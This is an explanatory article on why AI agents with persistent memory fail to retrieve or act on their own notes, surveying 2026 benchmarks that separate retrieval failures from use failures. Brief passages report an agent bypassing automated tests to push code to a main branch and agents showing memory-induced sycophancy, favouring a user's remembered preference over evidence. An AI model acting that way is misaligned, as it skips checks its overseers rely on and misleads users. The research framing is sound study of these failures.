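# Why AI agents fail to act on their own notes and memories

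## How an agent's note is stored, found and used

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, runs this loop, supplies the tools and controls what text the model sees. Many harnesses also give the agent persistent memory, which is text kept outside the model between sessions, in files or a database. Each entry is called a note. An agent that writes down a mistake should be able to avoid repeating it in later sessions, but agents often fail to do so.

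One small example comes from the AI Village, a project of the organisation AI Digest in which models from several companies work on goals set by the staff. For one week in May 2026 the goal was to run YouTube channels, and Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, spent much of it reviewing other agents' videos, according to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026). To avoid repeating itself, the model had a rule in its memory to scan the log of recent events for its own earlier message. It twice sent duplicate feedback because it had not run the scan. The following week the staff asked the agents to improve their memories, and AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) quotes the model's diagnosis, "rules in memory don't run themselves". A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but the model did repeat the mistake with the rule in its memory. By December,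 according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a machine-written profile, the same agent had acted on out-of-date information several times and had written itself a new numbered rule each time.

### Why a model needs notes at all

Training sets a model's weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The model therefore has what it learned in training, its parametric knowledge, in every session, but not what happened in yesterday's session. Its only other source of information is its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* states that each session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, begins with a fresh context.

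Lecture slides from UT Austin show the consequence in a single code repository. On Monday, an agent proposed a line of code that uses the version-control program Git to find the project's location on disk. On Windows, Git returns the path in a form that Python reads as a nonexistent folder. Sorting this out took 40 minutes and involved one wrong fix and one revert. On Wednesday, in a new session, the user asked for a related feature and the agent wrote the same line again.

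Keeping every past session in the context would help only for a while. The context has a maximum length, and long before reaching it a model recalls the contents less accurately, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot". Summarising the history makes room but can lose details. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an instruction from the first day of a project never to call the production database directly. The instruction may survive one round of summarising, but such a rare detail tends to be gone by the third. Most working agents rely on notes, though some researchers update the model's weights between tasks instead. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares the two approaches.

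Du writes the arrangement as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π receives an input x, its current goals g, and R(M, x), which is what a reading function R retrieves from the memory M. It then produces an action a. A writing function U updates the memory from the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward r. The model receives only R(M, x) from memory, so a note that R does not retrieve has no influence on the action, however good the note is. Later steps read from the updated memory, so one bad entry can affect many of them.

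### Three forms of persistent memory

The main forms differ in what decides whether a note enters the context.

When notes are stored as files in a folder, the agent decides which ones to read. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives a model commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory, and the developer's software carries them out. In the documentation's example, a user wants help with a customer-service ticket. The model lists the directory, sees the names and sizes of two files, one for service guidelines and one for refund policies, and opens the guidelines. If the refund file had contained a useful warning, the model would have started work without seeing it. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else, but the model still chooses which files to open.

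When the harness loads a file at every session start, the agent doesn't have to choose whether to open it. Claude Code does this with CLAUDE.md files, in which people write instructions, and with part of an automatic memory that the agent writes for itself. The automatic memory consists of an index, MEMORY.md, and separate topic files with the details. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or the first 25 KB of MEMORY.md, whichever limit comes first. It checks the file's size after each write and, near a limit, reminds the agent to shorten the index. Past a limit, the write still succeeds, but the harness returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index, because the next load will drop everything beyond the limit. Topic files stay on disk until the agent opens them, so Claude Code combines a file that is always loaded with a folder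 that the agent has to search. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent with a similar mixture. Its starting text includes its full file of general knowledge, but only a one-line summary of each entry about a past episode.

In a database searched by similarity, the harness uses scores to choose which notes to retrieve. The search depends on an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness computes a list for each note when it stores the note, and one for each request when the request arrives. It then scores the notes by how nearly their lists point in the same direction as the request's, commonly measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Finally, it copies the k highest-scoring notes into the context and leaves out the rest. This is called top-k selection, and the developer picks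 k.

The note most similar to a question may not be the most useful one. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago. That log may share few words or topics with the question, while a chat about crashes in general scores high. Developers can have a model rewrite the question before the search, or send several versions of it, but they are still guessing what the right note contains.

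### Raw trajectories and condensed lessons

Notes in any of these stores can hold raw trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did on an earlier task, or condensed lessons, which are short rules or summaries that a model has drawn from one or more trajectories. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses both and keeps them separate. Its factual records contain the task, the actions and observations in order, and the outcome, with no inferred rules. Its guidance is text that a model has synthesised from such records, under headings such as "Avoidance Rules".

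Reflection is the step in which a model writes down what went wrong or right and what to do next time. Consolidation is the later rewriting or merging of stored notes into fewer or more general ones. Du describes an agent that has three records of a user correcting a date format, on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and merges them into one line saying that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. The line uses fewer tokens and is easier to apply, but it omits the dates, so the agent can no longer notice that all three corrections concerned, say, one client's reports. A raw trajectory keeps such evidence, but it is longer, and the model has to work out the lesson in the middle of another task.

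### The steps from a lesson to an action

Seven things have to go right for a note to help an agent. The agent must write the note, the note must be correct, and the store must keep it. The harness or the agent must then retrieve it into the context. The model must then read it, judge that it applies to the current case, and act on it.

The first step, saving a note, can fail without anyone noticing. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a developer's account of building an app with Claude, describes an emergency in which fixes went straight into the main branch of the code without automatic tests. The agent saved no note about it. Four days later it bypassed the tests and pushed to the main branch again, and when Meiklejohn asked, it did not remember the last time. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code deliberately leaves some things out of its memory, including debugging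 fixes, because it can derive them from the code.

A note can be wrong even when many episodes have led to it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a guideline, drawn from many separate episodes, to keep fetching pages of results until one has fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service's default was 5, so the agent took the first page of 5 items for the last and missed the rest. The developers had ranked lessons by how often episodes produced them, which doesn't show whether a lesson is true.

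A memory system can lose important information when it stores an agent's note. *MemFail* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, gives an example in which a summary shortens "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts", omitting the severity that should govern a decision. *EdgeMem* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a system drops the key fact while summarising and then deletes the original, so no search method can recover it.

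Past this point, two kinds of failure matter most. In a **retrieval failure**, the needed note exists but does not reach the model's context, because it ranked below the top k, was beyond line 200 of the index, or was in a file the agent never opened. In a **use failure**, the note is in the context but the model acts as if it were not. The model may overlook the note in a long context, fail to recognise that it applies to the current situation, or favour what it learned in training when the note disagrees with it (a knowledge conflict). MemFail makes nearly the same distinction, between retrieval failure and what it calls reasoning failure, and counts only retrieval failure against the memory system.

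The context makes a good boundary because a harness can log exactly what text it sent to the model. The reading, judging and weighing happen inside the model, where an observer mostly has to infer them from behaviour. An agent can still cause a retrieval failure by its own decision, for example by ignoring a file name in its own folder. Text that the harness puts directly into the prompt has no retrieval step to fail, as *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out. The duplicate feedback in the AI Village was a use failure if the rule was in the model's context when it sent the messages, as its own account suggests.

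### A worked example with invented numbers

Assume for now that every note is correct, and take some invented figures. An agent writes down 90% of its lessons, and the store keeps 90% of those notes. When a later task needs a stored note, the note reaches the model's context 60% of the time. The model then reads it, judges it relevant and acts on it 55% of the time. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so we can multiply them. When a task needs a lesson, the chance that the lesson changes the action is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.55, or about 27%, even though each step succeeds more than half the time.

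| Step | Chance of success | Lost here, per 100 lessons | Result if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.90 | 10 | 30% |
| Kept | 0.90 | 9 | 30% |
| Retrieved | 0.60 | 32 | 45% |
| Used | 0.55 | 22 | 49% |

Use is the step most worth improving here, even though retrieval loses more lessons. Perfect retrieval would rescue 32 lessons, but the model would then ignore 45% of them, leaving a gain of about 18. Perfect use would gain 22. Similarly, an improvement of ten percentage points helps most at the step with the lowest chance of success, wherever it comes in the order. A developer who fixes the most frequent kind of failure can therefore pick the wrong step. Perfect writing and storage together would raise the total only to 33%.

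In practice, the steps also interfere with one another. Retrieving more notes (a larger k) might raise retrieval from 0.6 to 0.8 but crowd the context, so that use falls from 0.55 to 0.40. The result would be 26%, slightly worse than before. If one note in ten is wrong and the model uses wrong notes as readily as right ones, a tenth of the changed actions will be worse than they would have been without the notes. Better retrieval and use would also increase the number of these harmful changes.

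### What each kind of study can observe

An agent's final answer does not reveal these separate chances. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* that a bad write and a bad update both show up only when the agent reads its memory, and both produce the same fluent wrong answer. One way to tell the stages apart is to skip some of them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) asks a model each question under three conditions: with normal memory search, with the exact stored notes that contain the answer, and with the original event. If accuracy were 50%, 70% and 90% (invented figures again), search would account for 20 points of loss, writing and storing the notes for another 20, and the model's reading for the last 10. The study treats such differences as evidence of the likely stage of failure, not as causal proof.

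Other study designs test other steps. Benchmarks can separate retrieval failures from use failures if they fix in advance which note a task needs and record whether it reached the context. When the request gives no hint of what the agent should remember, they also test whether a search can find a note that does not resemble the request, and whether the model recognises that the note applies. Experiments with lessons that agents write for themselves give evidence about the first steps, whether the agent writes a note and whether the note is correct, though a final score also depends on all the other steps.

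Altered-note experiments give the model a note, change its content and compare what the agent does with each version. How much the behaviour changes is the agent's experience faithfulness. These experiments test only how the agent uses a note, not whether it would have written or found the note unaided. Knowledge-conflict experiments also focus on use, by giving the model text that contradicts its parametric knowledge. Tests with false or outdated notes examine use too, but in these the agent errs if it acts on the note. Studies of instruction files mostly concern use as well, since the harness loads those files without a search.

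Streams of recurring tasks test storing, finding and using notes together. Lenton and colleagues bring tasks back after gaps with fresh inputs, so the agent can reuse a stored method but not a stored answer. For a reset baseline, they run the same agent again with its memory wiped before each task. The difference between the two runs measures how much the memory helped, but it doesn't show which step limited the benefit. Long runs such as the AI Village let an observer watch notes accumulate and go out of date over weeks of real work. They usually lack a second run without the notes, so it is hard to tell whether a given note made any difference.

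## Benchmarks that separate notes not found from notes not used

In 2026, several research groups built benchmarks to distinguish retrieval failures from use failures. Most share the same basic design. The model answers each question with and without its memory, and a question it answers equally well both ways doesn't test memory. A person, a program or a second model then checks whether the retrieved text contained the needed information. A wrong answer counts as a use failure if the information was there and a retrieval failure if it wasn't.

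The groups largely share this procedure, but they reach opposite conclusions about which failure is more common.

### Three probes on questions about old conversations

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, answer 1,540 questions about LoCoMo, a set of ten conversations, each with about 600 turns over several sessions. They stored the conversations as raw chunks of three turns, as extracted facts, or as one summary per session. They searched each store by embedding similarity, by keywords, or by a hybrid method in which another model picks the best entries from both searches. Each of the nine combinations put five entries into the context.

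They then ran three checks, which they call probes:

- **Retrieval relevance.** A judge model marks each of the five entries as relevant to the question or not.
- **Memory utilization.** The judge compares the answers given with and without memory. It records whether memory made the answer better, made it worse, left it unchanged, or changed it without affecting whether it was correct.
- **Failure classification.** The judge sorts the wrong answers. It assigns a retrieval failure if the context lacked sufficient information, a utilization failure if at least one relevant entry was there, and a hallucination if the answer contradicts the entries.

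Retrieval failures made up 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the combination, while use failures made up only 4% to 8%. Hallucinations never exceeded 1.4%. Average accuracy was 57% with keyword search, 73% with embeddings and 77% with the hybrid. Raw chunks, which take the least processing to store, did best under two of the three search methods.

With raw chunks, moving from keyword search to the hybrid search cut retrieval failures from 35.3% of questions to 11.4%. Use failures changed little, from 5.1% to 6.2%, but their share of all errors grew from an eighth to a third because total errors fell by more than half.

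Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers gain more from better search than from more elaborate note-writing. But they also count as retrieval failures the cases in which the system lost the detail when it wrote the note, so no search could have found it. The judge also tended to mislabel use failures as retrieval failures. Human annotators sorted 200 wrong answers and labelled 39 as use failures, 16 of which the judge had labelled as retrieval failures. Of the 154 that annotators labelled as retrieval failures, the judge had labelled 7 as use failures. Correcting for these errors would raise the number of use failures somewhat, but retrieval would still be the larger problem in this test.

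### Filling in the details of an action

A request for action may contain much less information about what to search for than a question about a conversation usually does. In Shen, Li and colleagues' *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a user asks for a flight within the budget mentioned earlier, and the agent has to call a flight-search tool with the price set to $500, a number that appears only in the history. The benchmark has 400 such tasks. The researchers excluded any request from which a model could work out the correct call without the history.

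They sorted the errors of seven memory systems into five types:

- **Retrieval miss:** the needed evidence is absent from the retrieved text.
- **Retrieved but unused:** the evidence is there, but the agent doesn't use it.
- **Hallucinated default:** the agent makes up a value, or overrides the tool's default, where it should have kept the default.
- **Lossless retention failure:** the agent corrupts a long or structured value, for example by cutting off the end of a web address.
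- **Tool selection error:** the agent calls the wrong tool.

Retrieval misses dominated in the weaker memory systems and remained the largest class of failure in the stronger ones, where "retrieved but unused" took up a substantially larger share. This is expected when search improves and use does not, because the model now receives notes that the search used to miss but doesn't use some of them.

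Shen and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on sorting errors. They gave the model exactly the memories it needed and measured how well it filled in the parameters, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missing values. The model scored 10.0 with no memory, 30.7 with the best search and 53.8 with the correct memories supplied.

They take the 23-point gap between the last two scores as a sign that search is the main bottleneck. But even when given the right memories, the model scored 46 points below perfect. Some of that shortfall has causes other than ignored notes. The largest errors were in parameters the user had never specified, where models tended to invent plausible values. Some reference answers may also be wrong, since human experts accepted only 87% of a sample of the history's resolved contradictions. The main comparison used Qwen2.5 models, released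 in 2024, and newer models may well leave a smaller gap.

### Agents that have the right value and do not act on it

Use failures were far more common in *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), which tests agents in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, for example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount. In the hardest version, they change the amount in a session in between, and the agent has to use the new one. A program checks whether the database ends in the right state. In the pilot, agents without memory scored zero on these tasks in every domain and at every level of difficulty, so the information could only have come from memory.

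The study defines an ignore rate:

ignore rate = 1 − (episodes in which the agent acted on the correct values ÷ episodes in which the retrieved text contained all of them)

On the hardest tasks, embedding search retrieved the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, acted on it in 30. It failed to act on the value in the other 25, an ignore rate of 0.45. The published success rates imply that there were 60 of these tasks, so the search missed the value in about 5.

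The rate of 0.45 is probably a little high because the program looks for the exact value in the agent's tool calls and can miss one that the agent has reformatted. A human annotator who checked 100 episodes disagreed with the program on seven, and the agent had used the value in all seven. The number of episodes is also small, so even if they were independent, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 0.33 to 0.58.

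The agents' transcripts suggest why this happened so often. The search returned both the old and new refund amounts, with nothing to show which was newer. Some agents picked the old amount, some averaged the two, and some asked the user. A fact store that overwrites old values avoids this problem. Success on the hardest tasks ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 across the three domains with the fact store, compared with 0.35 to 0.70 with embedding search. A hybrid of the two did worse than the fact store alone, at 0.50 to 0.80, because the search brought the old values back.

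Mishra and Mishra also planted out-of-date records in the customer-support tasks. They define stale-memory harm as the success rate with clean memory minus the success rate with corrupted memory. At a corruption rate of 0.3, the hybrid lost 25 percentage points, the only loss that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fact store lost 20 points. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could have been chance.

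All these figures come from a $9.12 pilot of 9,940 episodes, which the researchers divided among so many combinations that each success rate rests on about 20 tasks. They then ran 13,500 more episodes on three models. Embedding search again did worst on updated facts, but its results were erratic. Three runs of the same customer-support test, each with newly generated tasks, gave success rates of 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75. An ignore rate from a single run could easily be as unreliable.

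### Errors after the right memory arrives

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, first checked four existing memory benchmarks, including LoCoMo. They ran Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, and looked at what it retrieved for each question. In 47% to 66% of all samples, the answer was wrong and Mem0 had not retrieved the evidence, while in only 6% to 14% the answer was wrong even though it had. They concluded that these benchmarks mostly measure search.

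In their own benchmark, the agent has to weigh its notes against other information. In one case, the user's history shows that they prefer a familiar AI model, "Atlas", but also contains evidence that another, "Boreal", makes fewer mistakes in financial reports. The user now needs accurate summaries of such reports, and the agent still recommends Atlas. The researchers call this memory-induced sycophancy, which means the agent follows what the user used to believe or prefer instead of the evidence. Three of the five tasks test whether an agent can keep a remembered preference from determining its answer. Another tests whether it follows the newer of two preferences, and the last tests whether it uses a valid preference when it should.

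Here the balance reversed. When Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote the answers, 61% to 62% of all errors in three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the right memory. The systems were Mem0; A-Mem, which writes descriptive notes and links them; and LightMem, which stores compressed summaries. The figure for A-Mem may be too low, because in three of the five tasks nearly all its errors came after it had retrieved the right memory.

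The split between failing to retrieve evidence and failing to use it varied widely by task and system. When a preference conflicted with evidence, A-Mem retrieved the evidence but still answered wrongly in 74% of cases, and a plain similarity search did so in 83%. On the same task, LightMem instead failed to retrieve the evidence and answered wrongly in 96% of cases.

The model that reads the notes matters just as much. A-Mem retrieved both the preference and the conflicting evidence in nearly every case, whichever model wrote the answers. Qwen3-8B answered 26% of the cases correctly, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82%. When the user had changed a preference and A-Mem retrieved both versions, Qwen3-8B answered 24% correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 73%.

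Instructions can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Xiang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to use preferences only when relevant and not to let them override evidence. With the full dialogue in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash then improved from 60% to 91% on conflicts between memory and evidence, but fell from 60% to 43% on the task where it should have used the preference.

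In many of these errors, the agent gave a remembered preference too much weight, which is the reverse of ignoring a note. When the evidence also came from memory, the agent failed to use a note as well, because it disregarded that evidence. A count of errors "after retrieval" combines overweighted and ignored notes, although a developer would need different remedies for them.

### Notes that the system has already deleted

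Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, studied memories too small to hold everything. The system receives ten facts and then two questions. It keeps only the last five facts, and a search passes the best three of those to the next stage. The needed fact did not reach that stage for 319 of 600 questions, and each time the system had already deleted it.

Search played no part in these failures because each question named the fact it was about. Replacing simple word matching with an embedding model changed nothing. The success rate was zero for facts followed by six or more others. The 319 failures confirm that better search cannot recover a deleted note, but they cannot be used to estimate how often working agents lose notes this way, because a system that keeps only the last five of ten facts must lose many of them.

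Huang repeated the test on SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about real text, to see whether the result depended on artificial sentences. When the system kept everything, embedding search now beat word matching, finding 98% of the needed sentences against 92%. When memory was limited, embedding search still never found more of them than the system had kept. In a further test on the artificial facts, a small language model, FLAN-T5-large, answered 300 questions from the retrieved text. The needed fact was missing from that text for 158 questions, and the model answered another 38 wrongly even though the fact was there.

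Huang found a related error in an earlier version of the same evaluation, which compared methods that could search the whole history with methods that saw only recent facts. The better search method appeared to have an advantage of 69 percentage points, but 53 of those points came from access to facts that the other methods had deleted. In any comparison of complete memory systems, the benefit of more storage can be mistaken for better search.

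### One retrieval failure traced through

*MemFail* shows ordinary retrieval failures, in which the note still exists but the search doesn't return it. Its test software can list everything in the store, so a judge model can check, in order, whether the information is there, whether its important details are intact, whether the search returned it, and whether the tested model used it.

In one traced case, the system received three facts in separate conversations: Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The question was what Carlos ends up doing on the kind of afternoons he adores. The search returned the fact about rainy afternoons and an irrelevant note that someone called Priyanka wears bright scarves on foggy mornings. It missed the other two facts about Carlos. The model picked "back up files" from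 five options instead of "post cheerful photos".

The question closely resembles the first fact but does not mention bread or photos, so a similarity search using only the question is unlikely to rank the last fact highly. An agent that searched again for "rainy afternoons" after reading the first result might have found the next fact in the chain.

*MemFail* labels this a retrieval failure because two of the three necessary notes never reached the context. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, it could count as a use failure because at least one relevant entry did. When a question needs several notes, the same agent behavior can therefore be classified either way, depending on the rule.

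### Why the studies disagree

The published figures use different denominators: some are shares of all questions and others shares of errors. Converted to shares of errors, they look like this:

| Study and setting | Needed information missing | Needed information present |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, nine combinations | 61–91% | 9–39% |
| Huang, memory of five facts, with a model answering | about 80% | about 20% |
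| Xiang and colleagues, three systems | 38–39% | 61–62% |
| Mishra and Mishra, updated facts, embedding search | about 17% | about 83% |

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In LoCoMo, the model receives a direct question and, once it has the relevant passage, usually only has to repeat the answer. In the refund tasks, it has to choose between an old value and a new one and then act.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested the same user preference with two kinds of task. They asked the agent about the preference directly, for example whether the user has any seasonal allergies, and separately gave it a request that the preference should influence, such as planning a spring picnic. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the whole history in its context, so it did not need to search for the preferences. When users had stated their preferences explicitly, it recalled 99% of them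 on direct questioning but acted on only 38% of those it recalled. The test is somewhat harsh, because a response passes only if it reflects the preference better than one written without memory, which may already suit the user if its advice is sensible. Still, the gap is so large that a benchmark of direct questions cannot show how often agents fail to use the information they have.

Memory size determines how many notes can go missing. A store that deletes half its contents will be missing many notes, while a model with the entire history in its context cannot have retrieval failures. Memory systems also differ in what they keep and return, as LightMem and A-Mem did on the same task. A weak model will fail more often than a strong one to use the notes it reads.

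The last source of disagreement is the judge model. Yuan and colleagues' judge was least reliable at telling retrieval failures from failures to use what was retrieved. In *MemFail*, the judge's labels matched human labels in 98.4% of 364 classifications. But none of the 364 was a case in which the model had the right notes and reasoned badly, so that check doesn't show whether the judge can recognise one. Mishra and Mishra searched the tool calls for the value instead of using a judge model, but their measure counts some used notes as ignored.

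### What sorting errors cannot show about cause

The label "use failure" does not show why the agent went wrong. In another case from *MemFail*, a dog called Nacho barks at passers-by only from the upstairs balcony, but the system stored this as a note that he "usually" begins there. Asked whether he will start barking while he is downstairs, the model answers that he probably will, since he often goes up to the balcony. The judge classifies this as a reasoning failure. But the answer fits the note fairly well, so the error arguably began when the system replaced "only" with "usually".

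A model may also have a good reason not to act on a note. Mishra and Mishra ran a small test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the updated refund amounts. With the full history available, it completed 75% of the tasks, while the three models in the main study completed all of them. The transcripts show that it quoted the remembered amounts correctly and then asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. A program that checks for the amount in a tool call would score this as ignoring the note, though asking for confirmation might be the right decision in a real customer-service department.

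Sometimes a failure doesn't involve memory. Before attributing a failure to the memory system, *MemAudit* (2026) checks whether the task could plausibly have called for the information. If the information never came up in the conversation, *MemAudit* then checks whether the assistant failed to raise the topic or the simulated user failed to elaborate.

Attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each part of its context at each step, can further divide failures to use a note. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) uses them to distinguish cases where the agent attended to the right part of its memory but still chose the wrong action from cases where it never attended to that part at the critical step. Sorting failures by the final answer puts both in the same class. Attention is only indirect evidence, because a high weight on a note doesn't prove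 that the note changed the action.

The most common label also does not identify the most effective repair, as the worked example with invented numbers showed. To find out how many errors a repair would correct, researchers have to change one thing and run the agent again. Shen and colleagues did this by supplying the correct memories, and altered-note experiments do it by changing the content of a note.

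## Tests in which the request does not mention what the agent should remember

A warning is most useful when nothing in the new task brings it to mind. A user who asks for a new feature has no reason to mention the problem with Git paths on Windows, and one who did mention it would hardly need the agent's note. But a similarity search is also most likely to miss the note when the request doesn't mention the problem.

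Such searches assume that a relevance score computed from the request alone can find any memory needed to answer it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) call this the retrieval hypothesis in *Keep It InMind*. They built a benchmark, InMind, from cases that break this assumption. In one example, a user mentions owning a cat and weeks later asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are toxic to cats, so the cat should change the answer, but the request mentions neither animals nor poison. The model can connect lilies with the danger to cats, but the search selects the notes before the model reads any of them.

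### How InMind plants a fact and tests it

Each of the 125 tasks has a personal fact, a direct question that asks for it, and an indirect request whose correct answer depends on it. In 113 tasks, the link between fact and request comes from a public document, such as official allergy guidance or a product recall. Experts wrote the other 12 tasks and checked all 125. The researchers began with 1,000 machine-written candidates and discarded 700 because word matching or a small embedding model, MiniLM, could connect the fact to the request.

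All the tasks share a background history of 47 conversation sessions. The memory system processes the first eight, and the researchers add the fact, with a short acknowledgement from the assistant, to the end of the ninth. The system then processes the remaining 38 sessions, any of which could make the fact harder to find or lead the system to overwrite it. After that, the researchers ask the direct question and make the indirect request.

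The study tested six memory systems, each with two embedding models. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and also judged them. In a separate check, it read the context without seeing the answer and decided whether the context contained the fact.

| Range across the six systems | With MiniLM | With text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the fact when asked directly | 76.0–99.2% | 76.8–100% |
| Had the fact in context for the indirect request | 0.8–5.6% | 2.4–12.0% |
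| Applied the fact to the indirect request | 3.2–8.8% | 5.6–14.4% |

With the larger embedding model, five of the six systems recalled more than 90% of the facts when asked for them. Most of the errors on indirect requests were therefore retrieval failures, as in Continual-ARC, where a harness failed to show the model stored rules.

### A tree-nut allergy and a macaron recipe

For example, when one of the six systems, xMemory, was asked directly, it correctly replied that the user had a tree-nut allergy and had developed hives after eating trail mix. It also listed almonds among the nuts to avoid. But when the user asked for a macaron recipe, it supplied one with 110 grams of almond flour and did not mention the allergy.

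The recipe was personalised all the same. It had a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession", so the search had apparently returned a note about mangoes. An invented ranking shows how that can happen. Suppose the user asks for a good macaron recipe for the weekend, and the harness retrieves the top five notes:

| Rank | Note | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to learn French baking | 0.71 |
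| 2 | Loves mango desserts | 0.58 |
| 3 | Made a lemon meringue pie for a birthday | 0.55 |
| 4 | Likes recipes with weights in grams | 0.49 |
| 5 | Usually cooks on Saturdays | 0.44 |
| 41 | Has a tree-nut allergy | 0.17 |

The first five notes all relate to baking, cooking or weekends. The allergy matters only because macarons contain almond flour, which neither the note nor the request mentions. Retrieving ten notes instead of five would not help, and retrieving 41 would fill the context with notes that matter much less.

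The real searches rarely found the right piece of conversation. The simplest one returned 5 of 487 pieces, and a random choice of 5 would include the right one about 1% of the time. With MiniLM, this search found it in 0.8% of tasks, partly because the researchers had used MiniLM to remove the easy cases. With text-embedding-3-large, which they had not used for the filtering, the same search still found it in only 6.4% of tasks.

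### What the controls rule out

The results on the direct questions rule out loss of the stored facts as the main explanation. To test whether the model could use the relevant fact, Li, Du and colleagues put it directly into the context with each indirect request. GPT-5-mini then answered 105 of the 125 requests (84.0%) correctly.

A better embedding model helps only a little. MiniLM represents each text with 384 numbers and text-embedding-3-large with 3,072. With the larger model, all six systems brought the fact into context more often, but none did so in more than 12% of tasks.

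Repeated searching did not solve the problem either. In A-RAG, the model plans its own searches for up to 15 rounds, yet it applied the fact in only 4.8% of tasks with one embedding model and 7.2% with the other. To find the note about the cat, a model would have to search for something like "does the user keep a cat?" even though the request doesn't mention cats. Lilies might also endanger a toddler or an allergic housemate, so the model would have to run several such searches.

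The judge's mistakes do not explain the gap. Experts reviewed 100 of its verdicts on whether an answer applied the fact and found 15 in which it had wrongly given credit. Some answers contained a generic warning that did not come from memory. A-RAG, for example, mentioned that macarons contain almonds without having retrieved the allergy. When the judge ignored the context and scored only the answers, the memory systems' scores rose to between 18% and 30%, still at least 56 points below the model that had the fact in its context.

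These rates apply to deliberately hard cases and don't show how often ordinary requests are this far removed from the notes needed to handle them. The test conditions behind the 84% also favoured the model, since it saw only the fact and the request, with no other history.

Models do much worse when they have to pick the fact out of a long conversation. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds new cases to the LoCoMo conversations. In its opening example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions, and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. The 11 models tested had the entire conversation in context, so retrieval could not fail. Even so, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an answer consistent with the earlier remark in only 26% of cases. Many of the cues are goals or values that the user only implies, which makes them harder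 to apply than a stated allergy.

### Keeping the fact in view or preparing it for later

As a remedy, Li, Du and colleagues tried a single text file that the harness always puts in the context. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrites the file, with instructions to keep only facts that would change its advice or that would upset or harm the user if forgotten. The file can hold 200 lines or 25,000 bytes, about the same as the part of Claude Code's memory index that loads automatically. With this file, the model applied the fact in 68.8% of tasks.

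The comparison changes more than whether the notes are always visible to the agent. GPT-5-mini maintained the file, while five of the six memory systems used the older GPT-4o-mini to build their notes. The instruction also favours the kind of fact the benchmark tests, and one user's important facts may fit in 200 lines more easily than the lessons from a year of work. Notes that are always visible can also lack the needed fact. MemoryOS includes a user profile in every context, but with the larger embedding model, the needed fact reached the context in only 7.2% of tasks. It promotes notes partly by how "hot" they are, which does little to promote an allergy that the user mentions once.

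Another approach is to predict, when storing a note, the situations in which it will matter. In *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes these situations down so that later requests can be matched to them. A note about a colleague's seafood allergy might carry the label "choosing a restaurant for a team dinner", which would match a request for a dinner recommendation. T-Mem scored 74.8% on the new LoCoMo-Plus cases, against 48.6% for the best earlier system in the comparison. Without its descriptions of whole scenes and of the future situations in which they might matter, it scored 52.6%. Removing the same descriptions lowered its score on the original LoCoMo questions by only 0.4 points, so a developer who tested only on those questions would have seen almost no reason to keep them.

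GPT-4o wrote T-Mem's answers, and it had scored only 21% with the whole conversation in its context. A short selection of relevant scenes may therefore help a model both find information and use it. The result is weaker evidence about isolated facts such as the tree-nut allergy. Removing the labels on individual facts lowered the score by only 0.25 points, because the benchmark's cues are short dialogues that hardly test those labels.

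*JustMem* (2026) separates finding the evidence from deciding how much of it to read in detail. It scored 62.6% on the same cases, compared with 31.7% for the strongest competing system.

### Letting the model decide when to look

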